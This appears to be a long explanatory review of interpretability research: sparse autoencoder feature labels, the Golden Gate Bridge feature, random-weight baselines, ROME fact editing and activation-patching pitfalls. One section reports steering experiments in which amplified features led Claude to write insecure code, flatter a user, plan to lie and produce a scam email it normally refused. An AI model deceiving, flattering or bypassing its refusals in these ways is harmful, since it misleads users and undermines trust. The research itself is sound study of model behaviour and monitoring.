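Better language models write better labels, but the labels can still be wrong in ways that are hard to notice by reading them. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma-2-9B that had a label about coding syntax and web development on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. A passage about HTML, written to match the label, did not activate the feature. The feature responds to the programming language Dart, and a sentence full of Dart terms raised its activation to 135.54, compared with its highest value on Neuronpedia of 80.589.

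The other feature is in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5 had labeled it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with several such verbs, including "checks" and "signs", produced zero activation. The feature actually activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. The label presumably fit the examples GPT-5 had read, since "hates" is such a verb, but it also covers thousands of verbs that don't activate the feature.

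He and colleagues chose these two cases to illustrate their method, so the cases show that such errors occur but not how often. Their broader measurements suggest the errors are common. They had a language model write text from each label and checked whether the text activated the feature. Across six layers of three models, Neuronpedia's default labels scored between 16 and 38 percent on this test.

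Their own method uses the test as a training signal. A model generates several labels for a feature, another model writes text to match each one, and the training rewards labels whose text activates the feature strongly. Plausible labels that produce less activation serve as negative examples. For one feature, the label changed from naval ships and their specifications, which scored 0, to the building, commissioning and fate of Royal Navy ships, which scored 1. Overall, the trained model's labels scored between 27 and 58 percent, higher than those from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every layer.

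The training rewards activation, so this test favors the method. Rewarding activation could also encourage labels that list a few reliable triggers and omit a feature's other triggers. This is less of a concern because the method also came first in most comparisons on a separate score for how well labels capture activating inputs. Still, the text generated from many of its labels does not activate the feature.

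### When top examples do no harm

Top examples are a good source of hypotheses. Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote better labels from strongly activating excerpts than from random ones, and using those excerpts this way is not circular as long as the label is tested on other data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues likewise consider selection "perfectly justified" when the results would be statistically independent of the selection criterion if there were no real effect. A researcher could choose a neuron because its top examples mention baseball, then test that label on new text from the neuron's whole range of activations. Once a label has passed such a test, top examples can also reasonably illustrate it.

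They are also suitable when the claim is only about the strongest activations. Suppose an engineer wants an alarm that goes off only when the invented neuron's activation is as high as in its top 20 snippets. Nearly all of the 9,400 other firings would be too weak to set it off. "Baseball" might accurately describe what triggers the alarm, but the engineer would still have to check new text that activates the neuron that strongly.

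## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the tests of sparse autoencoders

Neurons are hard to label partly because many of them have no single meaning. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would solve this by splitting a model's activations into new units, called features, with one meaning each. The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and for one day in May 2024 anyone could chat with a version of Claude that kept bringing up the bridge. Later tests showed that features from a network with random weights can look almost as meaningful as those from a trained one.

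### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the nearly perpendicular directions in which a layer may store more features than it has neurons. Its first half, the encoder, reads the layer's activations x and computes a strength for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

The second half, the decoder, has one direction d_i for each feature. It tries to rebuild the activations by adding up these directions in proportion to the strengths:

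x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts all the e's, c's and d's, and b, to minimize a loss. The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, is the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The left-hand term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The other term, weighted by λ, penalizes feature strength, which pushes the SAE to use only a few features at a time. This penalty includes the length ‖d_i‖ because training could otherwise reduce it by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

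A case with one feature shows what the penalty does. Suppose the feature's direction has length 1 and x extends a distance p along it. The best strength is the f that minimizes (p − f)² + λf, which is

f = p − λ/2, or 0 if p is less than λ/2

Weak features therefore drop to exactly zero, and the remaining ones are too small by λ/2. Templeton and colleagues believe this bias, known as shrinkage, significantly harms their SAEs.

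SAEs are attractive because the dictionary can be much larger than the layer, so "cat faces" and "fronts of cars" can each have their own entry instead of sharing a neuron. But the loss measures only how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations and how few entries it uses, not whether a person can understand those entries. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability.

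Anthropic researchers trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The largest had about 34 million features, though 65 percent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

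The features seemed easier to interpret than neurons. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model label 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations on new text, and the predictions were significantly better for the features. Most features also did not closely match any single neuron. For 82 percent of a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Researchers still dispute how large the advantage over neurons is. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared features with neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, which some researchers call key-value memories, and a later paper is titled *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

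### The bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues introduced the Golden Gate Bridge feature with excerpts from the 20 texts that activate it most, all of which mention the bridge. They also had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations from across the feature's range, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly describes the text). Strong activations almost always fit the label, while weaker ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges. The feature also activated on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

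This is much better evidence than the invented "baseball neuron" had. It mostly concerns how often the bridge is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably the feature fires when the bridge is present, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check.

The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed activation while the model answered questions. When asked about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature's label came from text that activated it, and the prompts in this experiment did not, so the test was not circular. However, activations that high never occur in ordinary use. The experiment shows that amplifying the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but not what the feature does at its usual strength.

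### Features for deception, flattery and dangerous code

The same paper presents features that could matter for safety. Each came with excerpts from its top 20 texts, and many also came with a steering experiment:

| Feature | Setting (multiple of its maximum) | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" an "unmatched genius" |
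| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

Templeton and colleagues repeatedly warn against concluding from this table that researchers had located a model's deceptiveness and could now monitor it. A model that has read about liars will have features for lying, and they point out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying are different things. They say the existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety".

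They also caution that the bridge and three other introductory features, which they chose for their straightforward meanings, do not represent the rest. They call one of their worked examples, about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, "somewhat cherry-picked". They think the model may contain orders of magnitude more features than they found. They add that a feature's effects could differ from what its activations suggest, though they had not seen this happen.

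### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours in the week of the paper's release. According to the company's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending $10 on the bridge's toll and write a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, called it "absurdly fun and weird". When Willison asked for pelican names, the model first suggested "Golden Gate".

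Anthropic sounded more confident in the announcement than in the paper. It wrote that being able to find and alter such features "makes us more confident that we're beginning to understand" how language models work, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". It correctly stressed that nobody had told the model to pretend to be a bridge. This makes the demonstration scientifically interesting, but a user could not have confirmed it from the chat, because a model with hidden instructions to bring up the bridge could produce similar answers.

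The demonstration showed clearly that strengthening this feature makes the model write about the bridge, and anyone could confirm this in a minute without statistics. But the feature was one of millions, and an unusually clear one. The demonstration gave users no way to judge whether a typical feature is labeled accurately, or whether a feature labeled "deception" would fire when a model deceives someone.

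### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps by randomizing the network's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained new SAEs on several versions of each:

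- the normal trained model
- a model in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the weights, either everywhere or everywhere except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input and output
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token, so that even the same word never looked the same twice

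They used a language model to label 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. The language model then used each label to judge whether markers in a passage highlighted the tokens that activate the feature. In the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. An earlier study of a one-layer model had also found a gap in label scores between trained and random weights.

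A random network can produce features with good labels because the text it reads is already structured. Suppose a few underlying causes z, such as which word is present, generate the input as x = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few causes are still present, in new directions, and an SAE can find them. It may learn a feature for the word "Tuesday" from a network that has learned nothing about days. Real networks also contain steps that this equation leaves out. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may even increase it, but the simulations do not show which effect matters more. Guided backpropagation can likewise produce outlines from an untrained network.

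The labels in this experiment are correct. A feature that fires only on "Tuesday" should be labeled "Tuesday", whatever network it comes from. But a high score does not show that the network had learned something and that the SAE had found it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores missed. For each feature they took the examples that activated it most and calculated the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t. The entropy of these shares,

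H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t

is 0 if the feature fires on a single token and 3 if it fires equally on eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since a feature that fires on eight unrelated words also scores 3. Even so, the result counts against the idea that SAEs find nothing in a trained model beyond what they find in a random one, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not make that claim. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current title puts the blame on the metrics.

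### Can an SAE find features that are known to exist?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made synthetic activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four current SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

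In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, where

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

so they accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The remaining design, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

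The task was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features when all were equally common. The other SAEs found almost none, yet still explained about 67 percent of the variance, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right features. These percentages should not be applied to language models, because the invented features fired independently of one another and real ones do not. TopK also lost its advantage when Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on real activations. Templeton and colleagues did find a similar bias towards common features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Chemical elements that appeared often in their training text almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely did not.

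### Partly random dictionaries

For real activations, mostly from the small language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part held at or near random values. In an SAE, the encoder determines when a feature fires and the decoder determines which direction it stands for, so they could restrict either one:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. The SAE can still learn when to use each one.
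- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine what each feature responds to. The SAE learns only the threshold for firing and the directions.

If the usual tests detect real features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three. In one test, GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 randomly chosen features from their top examples, then used each label to tell 50 activating passages from 50 random ones. Its accuracy was 0.87 for a partly random dictionary and 0.90 for a fully trained one. The test didn't include passages that nearly fit a label but don't activate the feature, so it may be too lenient to separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

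Two other tests concerned what the features can do. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurate a classifier is with that feature alone. Causal editing takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at making the change with success at leaving everything else alone. For one SAE design and one layer, the results were:

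| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs on probing (0.69 vs. 0.72) and editing (0.73 vs. 0.72), but "nearly match" would be fairer. As the table shows, the two baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline does so well on both tasks. Across all the models and layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

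There is also a question about how random the soft-frozen decoder really is. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r has the form

0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r, and training is free to choose it. The result can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have one of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. So the constraint leaves plenty of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of any particular feature, but a looser match may be enough to edit a fact. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. With completely frozen directions it fell to 0.55.

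The probing result is harder to dismiss, because completely random directions scored within 0.03 of trained ones. Among 73,728 features, some will track almost any topic by chance. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the editing test did not distinguish the dictionaries either, since every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design show that it clearly beats these baselines. The existing designs they tested do not consistently meet this modest standard.

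### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

It is hard to tell from average scores what goes wrong with individual features. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to repeat Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer.

The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

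The feature in the paper's title is a different one in layer 29. Its label was "references to coffee", but it fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labeled as about Morocco likewise fired on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

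Ronge and colleagues suggest that such cases undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. The cases do show that the labels were wrong, but the features behaved consistently, since "the letters coff" fits both the activations and the steering result equally well. Layer 29 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, where one might expect features to represent which piece of a word comes next. The wrong label could still mislead someone who relied on it, because suppressing the feature to prevent talk of coffee might also suppress words such as "coffin".

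Other features were harder to make sense of. One with a label about climate change was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens. Another, labeled as references to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee, and the researchers wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label. Only two of the five features responded more strongly than the others to their own list, and about one would be expected to do so by chance.

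These examples were also selected. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative survey, so they could not measure how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if a method is to be trusted in safety-critical settings. That is reasonable, because the successes that made SAEs famous were selected too. However, Ronge and colleagues used far smaller SAEs than Anthropic did, and larger ones might have separated some of these meanings.

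### Are the features useful?

Researchers can test whether a feature helps with a practical task without settling what the feature means. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for steering, which means making a model work a chosen concept into its answers. It found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. This is awkward for sparse autoencoders because their best-known success was a steering demonstration, though how reliable steering is in general is a separate question.

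Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, which found that SAEs can come close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. The improvement depended on choosing and labeling the features with a new procedure that learns from examples of the target concepts. This suggests that the dictionaries contained useful directions but the standard labels identified them poorly. The procedure also gives up some of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that they find concepts without anyone supplying examples.

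Results on other tasks were also discouraging. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features as inputs to classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Korznikov and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs generalize poorly across tasks and settings. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an update reporting negative results on practical tasks and a decision to give SAE research lower priority. The decision was significant because Google DeepMind had released a large public collection of SAEs the year before.

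In most of these tasks the researcher already knows which concept to look for. A method that learns from examples of the concept can target it directly, whereas an SAE can help only if its dictionary includes a suitable feature. Templeton and colleagues had reported a comparison that favored SAEs. They subtracted the model's activations on a few negative examples from those on a few positive ones, and steering with the resulting direction mostly failed where steering with the SAE feature had worked. But they gave the simple method only the handful of examples they had used to find the feature, and they did not claim that it would still do worse with more examples.

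### Looking for concepts nobody has named

SAEs may still have an advantage when researchers do not know what to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although its design makes this impossible. One feature active just before this reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they say they might not have predicted. When they set that feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and said that it could not actually forget it.

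They also cite a dispute about a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers had looked for features recording whether each square held a black or a white piece, but the model recorded whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The researchers had searched using the wrong categories, and an SAE does not require anyone to choose categories in advance.

The random controls are a weaker objection to using features as a source of ideas, because a researcher can tolerate some misleading features and test the promising ones. Raising the internal-conflict feature in one conversation produced a truthful answer, which makes the feature a good lead. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer, so the experiment does not show that internal conflict has a special role in the model's false claim.

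Failing to find a feature is much less informative than finding one. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60 percent of them. A search of the same SAE could therefore miss an unfamiliar kind of deception even if the model represented it.

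## Edited facts and steered outputs

Golden Gate Claude was persuasive because people could talk to it. Two years earlier, researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion had made a similar impression by editing a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also answered related questions as if the tower were there. Later experiments cast doubt on two conclusions that were easy to draw from this result, that the researchers had found where the model stored the fact and that the model now believed the new one.

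### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
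2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually makes the model fail.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that activation is how much of the answer's probability it brings back:

effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

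In tests of 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At that same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

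They tested this by writing new facts into one of those layers. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a matrix W in the feed-forward part as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, stands for the subject, and the product Wk, the value, stands for what the model recalls about it. To move the Eiffel Tower, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the tower's key k\* by averaging the layer's internal activations at the end of the name, over 50 short random lead-ins.
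2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model say "Rome" when the layer outputs it. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a".
3. It changes W so that the key k\* now produces v\*:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it keeps changes to other stored values small. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

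Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) · s, where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The factor s is 1 for the Eiffel Tower's key and close to 0 for most unrelated keys, so the edit has very little effect unless the text contains something with a key similar to the tower's.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

On their project page, Meng and colleagues show how the edited model responds to other prompts about the tower. When prompted about traveling there from Berlin, it writes as if the tower were in Rome. When prompted about nearby sites, it suggests places in Rome before naming the city. The page presents these examples under the slogan "Knowing differs from saying". The model seemed to be applying a new piece of knowledge rather than repeating a memorized sentence.

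"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presented much more evidence than this one example. It introduced a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert, and tested ROME on 2,000 of them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. After an edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9 percent of cases with the original wording and 99.1 percent with paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose facts should not change, it still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the new one 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.0 percent before editing. None of the other methods in the paper did well on both paraphrases and similar subjects.

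Meng and colleagues also tried editing at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, which roughly matched the causal tracing results. They took this to show an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the paper one of the most influential in one part of AI safety. According to the post, the paper's main finding is that such facts "seem to be stored" in early-middle layers. The post also reports that many people were surprised to hear about the method's limitations.

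### Was the fact stored where the edit worked?

Tracing and editing agreed when results were averaged across facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether they also agreed for individual facts. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability p of the new answer, as a share of the possible increase:

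rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

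ROME's consistent success leaves little variation for tracing to predict. The average rewrite score was above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures in that layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained much less of the variance in these experiments, 58.5 percent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most in a task they designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

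ROME's success in so many layers is a reason not to treat an edit as evidence of where a fact was stored. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold a fact, not that it held the original one. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so.

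Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. Tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact during a run, but it does not identify where changing the weights can override that fact. A good default layer is enough for someone who only wants to change the answer. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits models' moral judgments, uses ROME at its software's default layer without causal tracing.

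### Did the model believe the new fact?

Every question in the Eiffel Tower exhibit names the tower, and the edit depends on this, according to *But is it really in Rome?*. When a prompt was about Rome and didn't name the tower, the model still wrote about the Colosseum. When a prompt was about Paris, the model still placed the tower there. Another edit, which made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, had the same limitation. When the prompt identified her by one of her films instead of by name, the model still answered "French".

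ROME's formula predicts this, since the edit acts only on keys similar to the subject's. Meng and colleagues had written that edits are directional, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reverse statement need separate edits. The LessWrong post does not fault them for this, because they were not trying to change everything a model associates with a subject. It also points out that such a change is hard to define. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is unclear what "the famous tower in Paris" should refer to.

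Edits can also change a model's outputs about unrelated subjects. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model to say that the Louvre is in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". CounterFact's test for side effects would miss this because its prompts about other subjects never mention the edited one.

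They therefore made a harder version of the test. After an edit giving Darrieux English as her mother tongue, the original test might ask for the native language of Montesquieu, which should still be French. The new version first states the edit, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and then asks about Montesquieu. The table shows how often GPT-J gave the correct answer a higher probability than the one from the edit:

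| GPT-J | Original test | With the edit stated first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT, a version of ROME that edits several layers | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model also does worse on the harder test, since reading the word "English" makes it a more likely answer, but its score falls by 20 points and ROME's by 46. The formula suggests that ROME's score falls further because Darrieux's name activates the edit, which adds information favoring "English" to the model's activations. Later layers may then use that information to answer a question about someone else. Constrained fine-tuning, which is ordinary training with a limit on how much each weight can change, had milder side effects, but in Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, it produced the new answer for only 47.9 percent of paraphrases.

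Another way to test for belief is to ask about facts that follow from the new one. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of several thousand edits with such questions. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should say that Prince is Nicholas's sibling, name the new brother when asked about Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name), and include him among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. It should not change its answer about Prince's mother. The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions whose original answers the model had known.

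The editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent correct. They scored at least 86.8 percent on aliases such as "Prince Roger Nelson", but did much worse on facts that follow logically from an edit. In GPT-J, ROME got 53.8 percent of these facts right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 percent for popular ones, which have more related facts to update. Naming the subject made little difference on GPT-2, where ROME answered 37.9 percent of two-step questions correctly when they named the subject and 37.7 percent when they only described it.

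Cohen and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This scored more than 10 points higher than ROME with one model and 29 points higher with another. The models could therefore work out many of the consequences when the prompt stated the new fact, so weak reasoning alone does not explain ROME's low scores. In a sample of 200 ROME failures on GPT-2, the model kept its original answer only 27 percent of the time, gave a non-answer such as "a mystery" 31 percent of the time, and otherwise produced a wrong object or unrelated text.

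*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. In one example, one edit changes the creator of the film WALL-E from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and another moves the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The model then has to name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered. Each chain had up to four edits, and the researchers asked each question in three ways and accepted a correct answer to any of them.

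| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Questions answered | Questions answered when reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing (original answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |

Even before the edits, GPT-J answered only 40.5 percent of such questions, although Zhong and colleagues had chosen chains in which it could recall every fact. After the edits, it could recall every individual fact in 84.6 percent of the chains. If it had combined the new facts as well as it combined the old ones, it would have answered about 34 percent of the questions (0.846 × 40.5). Reasoning step by step probably helps because the model writes out each subject's name, which activates the edit.

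Some of these tests are harsh. The WALL-E chain is bizarre, and Meng and colleagues designed ROME to study single facts, not to apply several edits at once. The models are also very small by today's standards, and Cohen and colleagues found that ROME did better on larger models. But researchers have kept finding the same kind of weakness. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the most challenging category of related facts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests ROME on GPT-J with two-step questions, separating those in which the edited fact comes first from those in which it comes second. It also scores each step by itself, which helps distinguish failing to recall the new fact from failing to use it.

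ROME changes more than a memorized sentence, since its edits survive paraphrasing and affect what the model writes about the subject. But the edited models' outputs mostly did not reflect the obvious consequences of the new facts, so the edits fell short of creating new beliefs, if believing a fact includes drawing obvious conclusions from it.

### How a patch can wake a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, offer an explanation of how ROME can work in a layer that does not hold the fact. They studied a precise kind of activation patching that changes activations along one direction only. Let h be a layer's activations on the current prompt, h′ its activations on another prompt, and u a direction of length 1. The patch gives

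h + (u·h′ − u·h) u

If this changes the model's answer to suit the other prompt, it is tempting to conclude that the model uses u to represent whatever differs between the prompts. A tiny network, based on an example in the paper, shows why that can be wrong. It takes a number x and computes three hidden units, with values x, 0 and x. Its output is

0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3) = x

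Unit 3 alone determines the output. Unit 1 also contains x, but it is disconnected because the output does not depend on it. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input.

Suppose the network is running on x = 1, so its hidden units are h = (1, 0, 1), and the patch comes from a run on x = 5, with hidden units h′ = (5, 0, 5). Let u = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), an equal mixture of units 1 and 2. Then u·h is 1/√2 and u·h′ is 5/√2. The patch multiplies the difference, 4/√2, by u to get (2, 2, 0) and adds this to h, so the hidden units become (3, 2, 1).

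| Patched from x = 5 into x = 1 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The mixture u | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along u makes the network output 5, as if x had been 5, although unit 3 still has the value 1. The patch uses a difference in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant unit, giving it a value that no ordinary input produces. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that u carries x through the network.

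Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model had to choose the right name to complete sentences about two people, and the researchers used gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, would make it prefer the wrong name. They searched both a feed-forward layer that contributes little to the task and the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction, which is the part that has no effect through the relevant later weights.

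| Patch | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The percentages show how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100 percent, the model preferred the wrong name on average. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself. Patching the entire layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Their result for the residual stream held up, so they do not reject this kind of patching in general.

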